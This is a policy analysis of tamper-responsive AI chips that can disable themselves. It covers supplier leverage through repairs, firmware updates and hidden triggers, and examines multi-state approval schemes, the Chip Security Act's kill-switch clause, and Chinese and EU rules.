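Apple admitted that its software had disabled phones in the "Error 53" case. The iPhone 6 has a fingerprint sensor in its home button, and the factory pairs each sensor with its phone. In 2015 and early 2016, some phones whose buttons had been replaced at independent shops stopped working after their owners installed a new version of the operating system. Apple at first defended the software's check for a matching sensor as protection against malicious sensors. In February 2016, it apologised, described the check as a factory test that should not have affected customers, and released software that revived the phones but left the replacement sensors switched off.

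Later that year, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by customers. Australia's consumer regulator also sued, and in 2018 the Federal Court there ordered Apple to pay A$9 million for telling at least 275 customers that they had lost their right to a remedy because of an outside repair. The court penalized Apple for those statements and did not decide whether a maker may build such a check into a product.

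An AI chip's supplier could gain similar control if every repair inside a sealed tray needed its approval. At the rates estimated earlier, a fleet of 100,000 chips in eight-chip trays would need about 4,000 to 6,250 new parts a year. If each fault put a tray out of service and the supplier approved no repairs, 27% to 39% of the trays would be out of service after a year. Refusing repairs would work more slowly than a stop order, but the supplier could still choose which customers to refuse and resume approvals once they gave in.

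The buyer and supplier could limit this leverage by agreeing on a definition of tampering before the sale. It would list physical events, such as a break in the mesh, and exclude the chip's location, the date and the repairer's identity. Serial numbers are harder to exclude, because Apple's worry about malicious parts also applies here. A fake network card inside a sealed tray might let the owner bypass flexHEG's guarantee processor. Apple's eventual solution suggests a compromise, in which the device treats the new part as untrusted but otherwise keeps working. That is less useful in a server, because a tray can't join a cluster without a trusted network card.

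Somebody would therefore still have to approve parts, and a joint repair team is safer than the supplier alone. The supplier's members could still delay repairs by not turning up. An agreement could set a deadline after which the rest of the team may go ahead, but the owner could then cheat whenever the supplier's inspectors were late for an honest reason.

Laws that protect repair wouldn't solve the problem either. Woźniak cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, and may disable a function that interferes with its operation. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't apply to its trains, because the researchers corrected no errors. Such a right is valuable to a train operator, but if the owner of an AI chip could lawfully disable any function that stopped the chip from working, the owner could disable the tamper response too.

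### Updates that act as delayed commands

A fair definition of tampering protects the owner only as long as nobody can change it. Secure boot lets a chip run any firmware with a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key can rewrite any part of the trigger that is in firmware. Suppose a chip normally runs at 70°C and erases its operating key above 110°C. The supplier could release an update that fixes a security flaw but also lowers the limit to 60°C. Each chip that installed the update would erase its key the next time it did any heavy work. The result would be much the same as if the supplier had sent a stop order.

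Both repair disputes involved updates. BadCyber reports that an undocumented sequence of button presses, in the cab and on the computer's screen, could unlock some of the Polish trains. After the media reported that a locked train was running again, an update removed this option. Phones with Error 53 had often worked for months with replacement buttons until the owner installed an update.

An owner who distrusts an update can refuse to install it, unless the old firmware expires. In the flexHEG design, an onboard clock tracks the lifetime of each version, and the device locks down if the owner hasn't installed a new one before the old one expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps a month for the first versions, when bugs are most likely, and longer ones later. If a single supplier signs all the updates, the owner can keep using the device only as long as that supplier keeps signing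 new ones.

One remedy is to build the trigger entirely from circuits that firmware cannot adjust. This suits the separate tamper circuits in flexHEG, but nobody could correct a mistake. If a sensor drifted with age and triggered falsely, the owner would have to accept the losses or replace the chips. A compromise is to let firmware adjust each limit only within a range that the circuits enforce. For example, an update could move the temperature limit between 100°C and 120°C but never down to a normal working temperature. The designers would have to get the range right for every sensor before the first sale.

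The other remedy is to require signatures from several states, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers. The factory would put the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. As with shared licences, any *k* of the *n* approvers can authorise an update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it.

Suppose the approvers are the supplier's government, the buyer's government and a third state, and the supplier's government wants the update that lowers the temperature limit to 60°C.

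| | Two of three signatures | Three of three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Who can force the change | The supplier's government and the third state | Nobody, unless the buyer's government agrees |
| Who can block it | Any two governments | Any one government |
| What protects the buyer | The third state's refusal | Its own refusal |
| Who can block an urgent security fix | Any two governments | Any one government |

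If two of the three states must sign each software change, the buyer is safe only if the third state won't side with the supplier. If all three must sign, the buyer can block any change, but so can the other two. If every version expires, the supplier's government could refuse to sign the next one and wait for the buyer's chips to lock down.

This threat would normally hurt the supplier's country too, because its own chips would need the same update. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the update.

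To make vetoes less dangerous, they propose different requirements for changing the rules and for keeping them. New firmware would need every approver's signature, but fewer signatures could extend the life of the current version. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can make all the chips lock down by refusing | Who can secretly keep old firmware running |
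|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three acting together | Any one |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Any one | Nobody without the other two |

The last column matters when the approvers have agreed to tighten the rules. One of them might publicly sign the stricter update but secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that the update existed. Attestation would help, because each chip could report its firmware version, but a state could claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which could prevent conflicting signatures. They leave the details to further research.

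Requiring two of our three governments to sign an extension looks like the best compromise, since neither the supplier nor the buyer could act alone. The buyer would still be exposed if the other two worked together. A larger group would make such collusion harder. But if new rules need unanimous approval, each additional member also makes it harder to respond to new dangers, because the member most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

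Some states might prefer to vote on updates, with larger countries getting more votes. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes to pass, a state needs 34 to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie subtract the required votes from the total and get 33, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because otherwise a majority could pass rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

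Signatures are useful only if the approvers understand what they are signing. An update could contain a list of serial numbers and an instruction to disable those chips. Each government would therefore need the source code, a way to check that the finished firmware came from that code, and enough time to study it, which it might not have in an emergency.

### Who can revive a disabled chip?

A supplier that can't disable chips at will may still be the only party able to revive them. It would then have leverage whenever a false trigger, a flat battery or a fleet-wide fault shuts chips down.

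This control can be worth a lot to a supplier, as the Polish train operators learned. *We've not been trained for this*, the researchers' summary of a later talk, reports that operators told parliamentary hearings they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took the company ten minutes. According to BadCyber, Lower Silesian Railways, the operator of the 11 trains, was so short of trains that it decided to give Newag the remaining servicing and end its contract with SPS. SPS kept the contract because the researchers got a train to start less than an hour before the operator's representatives arrived.

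The earlier formula for coercion shows why an owner might pay so much. When the chips are already disabled and the supplier can reliably restore them, the owner's chance of losing them is 100% if it refuses a demand and close to zero if it complies. The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to nearly the chips' full value.

That value depends on how many chips have failed. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 100, worth $3 million at $30,000 each, which is too little to change any government's foreign policy. But if a shared fault disabled the whole fleet, the owner would need the supplier's help to recover $3 billion worth of chips. A supplier that charges for recovery also has less reason to prevent false triggers, since it profits from them.

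The simplest remedy is to have the chip erase only its attestation key. An honest owner then needs the supplier's help much less, but a dishonest owner can also keep using the chip.

Owners could also keep spare chips. A 1% reserve would cost $30 million and cover ten years of false triggers at the illustrative rate, though the spares would be outdated long before the owner had used them all. The reserve would help little if a fault disabled the whole fleet, and spares of the same design might have the same fault.

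For larger failures, several states could share the authority to install new keys. If recovery needed approval from two of the same three governments, the supplier could not block it alone, because the buyer would need only one other approval. But the buyer and a friendly third state could also re-enable chips that the buyer had tampered with. The approvers could require an inspection report first, although inspectors might miss a careful modification, as the designers of IBM's cards feared.

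Shared keys are also useless if the tamper response has destroyed the chip's circuits, or if the inspectors decide to scrap it. The owner then needs a replacement, and only a few companies can make one. Aarne and Petrie recommend that owners send failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody can hide tampered chips among the broken ones. An agreement that required this should also guarantee that every chip the facility accepted would be replaced from a stockpile outside the supplier's country. Otherwise, each accidental failure would make the owner slightly more dependent on the supplier.

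### Functions the buyer can't see

A buyer who has read the published design still can't be sure the chip matches it. The chip might contain an undocumented receiver, or a second trigger that responds to a certain pattern in ordinary network traffic. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and such a circuit might need only a few thousand.

Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. A 128-bit trigger has 2<sup>128</sup> possible patterns, and a tester trying a billion per second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all.

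The Polish trains had undocumented triggers and undocumented communications equipment. In one train, the researchers found a device connected to a mobile-phone modem. The train's computer was sending the device information about the locks, and removing the device didn't stop anything else from working. This is evidence that somebody could monitor the locks remotely, but not that anyone could operate them that way.

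Another train had a trigger that needed no communication. Its computer reported a compressor failure if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. This matched a service planned for November 2021, but the train went in early and didn't return to traffic until January 2022. The month condition was then false until November, and on 21 November 2022 the train would not run. The same conditions would stop it for the last ten days of every November and the last eleven of every December. An owner can block hidden commands by disconnecting a data centre from the internet, but this would not stop a trigger that depends on a date.

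A hidden trigger is better suited to sabotage than to coercion, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. To coerce a buyer, the supplier would have to reveal the trigger, perhaps by disabling a few chips as a demonstration. The buyer could then start looking for a defence, and customers in other countries would have good reason to stop buying. A supplier might use such a threat once in a serious crisis, but probably not in routine trade disputes. Even a supplier that had installed no trigger would find it hard to prove that its chips don't contain one.

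Open designs are a partial remedy because they let anybody look for suspicious features. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and two other open-source projects, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the Caliptra security module. But a weakness can be too subtle to notice, and they cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers. Rivals might therefore design the most sensitive parts together and make each side justify every choice. Joint design would be especially useful for the enclosure, because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical barrier is sound than that a program is correct.

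States that can't work together could each contribute a complete component. In one version, all data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could use a back door in its own processor to break the rules unnoticed. But either bloc could stop the device by making its processor produce a wrong output, so this arrangement protects better against secret cheating than against coercion.

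In another version, each bloc would make the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips. The same objection seems to apply to any enclosure that contains the erasure circuit, since a hidden receiver there would let the bloc that made it disable the chips by remote command.

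Someone also has to check that the factory builds the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each major bloc work inside the plants, with cameras and strict access controls. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, and each finished processor would go to a randomly chosen testing site that the manufacturer doesn't run. Customers would receive randomly selected devices, so a supplier couldn't easily send altered ones to one country. These measures mainly cover the guarantee processor. The AI chip beside it would probably remain a company's proprietary design and could contain a hidden function instead.

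The last check is to take some devices apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. Inspectors would feed it unusual inputs, set off its tamper response, and photograph at least some of the chips in enough detail to compare them with the design. If a fraction *p* of devices goes to the inspectors and *n* devices are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

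1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the result is 63%. (Their footnote mistakenly calls this the chance of sampling none.) The table gives other cases for a fleet of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each.

| Compromised chips | Chance of sampling at least one, if inspectors take 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they take 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
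| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Cost of the chips destroyed | $3 million | $30 million |

Inspectors have a 95% chance of sampling at least one compromised chip if they pick about 3/*p* chips at random, where *p* is the fraction of chips that are compromised. Random sampling isn't good enough against a spy who needs only one weak chip to steal an AI model, but a supplier that wants to threaten a whole country has to compromise a large part of that country's fleet. If half the chips in a fleet of 100,000 had a hidden trigger, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include dozens of them. The buyer could pick the sample from its own deliveries without the supplier's cooperation.

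Recognising the hidden function is harder. Inspectors need the original design for comparison, and some changes don't show up in the wiring. For example, a manufacturer can alter the impurities in a few transistors so that they are permanently on or off. If inspectors have only a 10% chance of spotting the change in a compromised chip, the 63% in the example falls to 10%, and even this assumes that the chance is independent for each chip. If every compromised chip hides the trigger in the same way, inspectors who miss it in one will probably miss it in the rest.

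### New rules behind the same seal

A tamper response stops the owner from removing whatever rules the chip enforces, including rules added after the sale. Suppose a country buys chips whose guarantee processors only verify how much computing a training run uses. Two years later, the supplier's government decides to require a monthly licence for foreign customers, and the supplier adds the requirement to the next firmware update. The buyer can't keep the old version because it expires, and opening the enclosure to escape the licence would destroy the chips. The buyer now depends on the supplier's permission every month, even though the tamper response hasn't changed since the sale.

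The buyer could ask for what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, which allows later rules to be more permissive but never stricter. The easiest way to do this is to make updates optional, because owners would then install only the ones they liked. A ratchet would prevent the supplier from adding a licence, but it would also prevent a group of states from restricting a newly discovered danger. Owners could also leave security flaws unpatched if the flaws helped them evade the rules.

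Another safeguard is to permit some uses permanently. If the firmware expired, the chip could still run any calculation in a small enough cluster, or programs that the approvers had declared safe, such as a particular medical model. A supplier's refusal would then stop large training runs but leave many everyday services working. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions, and don't think major states would accept these uses as a substitute for frontier research.

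In the most ambitious version of flexHEG, the chips would enforce rules that the participating states had jointly approved. Petrie and colleagues give the example of requiring standard safety tests during large training runs. The chips would accept new rules only with the agreed signatures, so the supplier's government couldn't add a licence on its own. Participants also couldn't suddenly abandon the agreement, because their chips would keep enforcing the old rules. Under an agreement based only on verification, by contrast, a state could leave overnight and use all of its chips for a forbidden project.

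Rivals might still refuse the arrangement, partly because a chip can't detect every dangerous calculation. The larger worry is that one state might find a flaw that lets it escape the restrictions on its own chips while everyone else's stay restricted, and then block the update that would fix the flaw. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make the arrangement unacceptable to many key states.

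They use a simple model to explore whether an agreement would last. Two rival states each gain 1 if both keep to it. If one breaks it, both start to race. Winning the race is worth *U*, there is a chance *r* that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and the state that broke the agreement wins with probability *w* if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

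*U*(1 − *r*)*w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider *U* = 1.5 and *r* = 10% reasonable. They base *r* partly on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement is stable if *w* is below 74%. The values of *w* in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | *U* | *r* | *w* | Value of breaking the agreement |
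|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others notice quickly and respond | 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Others notice, but their chips still enforce the rules | 1.5 | 10% | 90% | 1.22 |
| The same, with a greater risk of catastrophe | 1.5 | 30% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Others respond quickly, but winning is worth more | 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 |

In the second row, the seal meant to make the agreement reliable gives a successful cheat a longer lead, because honest states can't quickly free their own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless breaking the rules for even a few hours could give one side a decisive advantage. The result is sensitive to *U*, which nobody can measure, and to *r*, about which governments may disagree widely.

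The model also assumes that the two sides are equals, which leaves out most of the countries that buy AI chips. A state that can make its own chips could gradually leave a ruleset agreement by producing chips without the controls, but a state that imports all its chips could not, so it would need a stronger say over the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a single approver, which would give the group, but not its individual members, a veto over new rules.

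Rival powers are therefore more likely to accept chips that verify what they are doing and erase their attestation keys if somebody opens them. They could reject enforced rules at first and still reach an agreement. But an importing country's realistic alternative to jointly approved rules may be firmware that only the supplier signs. The country could reasonably prefer joint approval, even with a weak vote, because the supplier would at least have to persuade other governments before changing the rules.

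## Do current laws and proposals call for chips that disable themselves?

The main proposals don't call for chips that disable themselves. The closest American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to detect smuggled AI chips. By June 2026, its text included a clause stating that it did not direct the government to require kill switches. Congress was close to passing some version of the act in early December 2026, but negotiators had not yet released the final text.

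### How the wording on tampering changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The first version of the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It would also have required companies with export licences to report any credible information that somebody had tampered with a chip or tried to.

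The bill also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to prevent tampering and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That phrase could cover a stop order, a licence lapse or a lock that erases the operating key. If Commerce found any of these measures appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study. The original bill didn't mention self-disablement, but it could have led Commerce to require it.

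Later versions were milder. Under a July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, on-site audits counted as a security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The table compares that amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with the original.

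| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion, such as audits, company statements or location checks |
| Duty to report tampering | Mandatory for licence holders | Commerce may include it in its final rule |
| Study of ways to prevent tampering | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
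| If the study finds suitable measures | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Study of modifying illegally acquired chips | Yes | No |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The section doesn't direct Commerce to require them |

Under the June text, a company might have to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce would first have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the checking mechanism. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, because a failed check would prompt an inquiry without shutting down the chip.

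The tampering study would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the protections on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate this cost for tamper-sensing enclosures, and the case for building them depends on it. The study could therefore be useful even if Commerce never required an enclosure.

If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and a requirement based on it could come as late as the end of 2030. Commerce could move faster, but if it took that long, many of the chips now in data centres would be out of date.

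### What the kill-switch clause covers

Under the clause, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's two examples are a kill switch and a geofencing mechanism, which locks a chip based on its location.

The clause does not distinguish between remote and local shutdown. A chip that erases its operating key becomes useless whether a remote government command or a broken tamper-detection mesh triggers the erasure, so a mandate for self-disablement would fall under the clause. The word "may" broadens the clause further, because a false trigger could disable an honest owner's chip.

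The clause might even cover an enclosure that never disables anything. If the enclosure trapped heat and forced the chip to run more slowly, the chip's manufacturer could argue that the enclosure hindered the chip's capability. Sensors that only detect and report tampering shouldn't have this problem, as long as they don't slow the chip.

Erasing only the attestation key is harder to classify, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the clause applies. The chip would still calculate at full speed, which suggests that the clause doesn't apply. But attestation is one of the chip's functions, and a cloud company that relies on it to reassure customers would lose something it had paid for.

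| Mechanism | Does the June text allow Commerce to require it? |
|---|---|
| Audits and inventories | Yes, the text lists them |
| Location checks in software or firmware | Yes, the text lists them |
| Tamper sensors that only report | Probably, after the study |
| Erasing the attestation key | Unclear |
| Erasing the operating key or destroying circuits | Covered by the clause |
| Licence lapse | Covered by the clause |
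| Location-based lock or remote disablement | Covered by the clause, which names both |

The clause limits what the section requires. It doesn't forbid manufacturers to build self-disabling chips or customers to buy them.

The clause may not completely prevent Commerce from requiring them either. It states only that the section does not *direct* the Secretary to require such mechanisms, which is weaker than a ban. Commerce might argue that it could still require them under its power to demand "enhanced" security. Opponents would reply that Congress named kill switches because it didn't want them, and the opponents' argument would probably be stronger.

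Commerce might also be able to require a tamper response under existing export law. It already attaches conditions to export licences, so it could try to make the feature a condition of a particular sale, and the June text doesn't direct the Secretary to limit the department's other enforcement powers. Demanding the feature from some countries but not others could revive the coercion problem, although the tamper response itself would still give Commerce no way to stop a chip later.

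Two other limits would make the act less useful for an agreement between states. The section doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the checks could run on chips with no enclosure to stop their owners from interfering. The section also doesn't apply to chips in the United States. A rival would be unlikely to accept sealed chips in its data centres if American data centres had none, so a mutual agreement would need a separate law.

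### The defence bill in December 2026

Huizenga's amendment apparently never reached the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments to the defence bill, *H.R. 8800*, has one entry under Huizenga's name, which concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. House Republicans (2026) announced the House bill's passage in July.

The Chip Security Act did better in the Senate. In mid-July, several sources expected a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act (which would restrict chip sales to China) and the MATCH Act (which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment), according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. By late August, all three were in the Senate version, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them, according to *Right-leaning US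 groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the final package. Negotiators expected to release the text within days.

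Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring and doesn't mention the kill-switch clause, so it was unclear on 4 December whether the clause had survived. Dropping the clause would remove the clearest obstacle to mandatory self-disablement, but the law would still have to require self-disablement or let Commerce require it.

### Can manufacturers do what the bill requires?

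In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, disagrees. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

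Nvidia's recent behaviour supports Foster. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits. This requirement strongly suggests that tracking is feasible, although a smuggler who controls the server may still be able to deceive the software.

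This dispute is little evidence of whether self-disabling chips are feasible, because a location check can use software on existing chips, whereas a tamper-sensing enclosure needs new hardware. If manufacturers doubt that they can track chips, they will probably object much more strongly to sealing them.

The bill's supporters present it as a measure against smuggling, and none of the goals they describe requires a chip to stop working. Huizenga says the bill would scale up the best existing security practices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter to congressional leaders, argues that letting adversaries buy or access advanced chips is dangerous. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips tagged so that the government can tell which country they go to.

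Nvidia rejects kill switches, and the location checks that the CAIS Action Fund supports would not include one, so the two sides are closer on this issue than they seem from their arguments. The June clause lets Congress require tracking without deciding whether hardware should ever enforce a rule by itself.

Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version called for "periodic" inspections, which owners might be able to predict. The June text uses the same word. An owner with a few days' warning could move tampered chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Unannounced inspections would be a cheap remedy.

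### Weapons sold abroad

The United States treats weapons differently. A 2015 Defense Department directive sets anti-tamper policy for critical technology in weapons, whether for American forces or for export. The policy aims to prevent or delay reverse engineering, so that a buyer, or an enemy who captures a weapon, can't easily copy the technology or learn how to defeat it.

The public policy makes programmes responsible for identifying what needs protection and planning how to protect it, and doesn't prescribe a single response to tampering. In 2004, Congress's audit office gave software encryption and protective coatings as examples of anti-tamper techniques. The detailed technical guidance is restricted, so outsiders can't tell how many exported weapons erase keys or destroy components when somebody opens them.

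This is a useful precedent because foreign governments knowingly buy equipment they aren't allowed to open. But they may accept this more easily in a weapon than in an AI chip. The protection in a missile hides the seller's secrets and normally leaves the buyer free to fire the missile, while in an AI chip it could also enforce limits on what the buyer computes.

Buyers of weapons also worry about remote control. In March 2025, some European politicians and commentators feared that the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters their countries had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. The buyers still depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts, and a supplier of sealed chips could keep similar leverage.

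### Chinese and European rules

China criticised the American bills in July, when the three measures were heading for the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The protest was diplomatic and set no rule about what chips may contain.

China's Cybersecurity Law, whose latest revision took effect in January 2026, forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs. A hidden off-switch would probably break that rule, and the regulator has questioned Nvidia about this kind of risk in its H20 chip. The law doesn't specifically address a published tamper response that no outsider can trigger.

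China's national standard for cryptographic modules already provides, at its higher levels, for devices that erase their keys when somebody opens them. It closely follows the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, which does the same. If China objected to self-disabling AI chips, it would therefore more likely object to who designed them and what rules they enforced than to the erasure itself.

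The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models and does not require chips to disable themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. Manufacturers must protect programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and keep essential functions available after an incident. These requirements are meant to protect the user. They don't expressly ban a chip that disables itself when its owner tampers with it, but a manufacturer might struggle to justify making a product unusable in response to an incident.

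EU repair rules could be a more immediate problem. A 2019 ecodesign regulation bars manufacturers of many servers from using sealing techniques that prevent people from removing processors, memory, graphics cards and some other parts for repair or reuse. If the regulation covers a particular AI server, a sealed tray that erased its chips' keys when opened would be hard to reconcile with it. An enclosure around each accelerator would fit the rule better, because a technician could still remove the whole accelerator.
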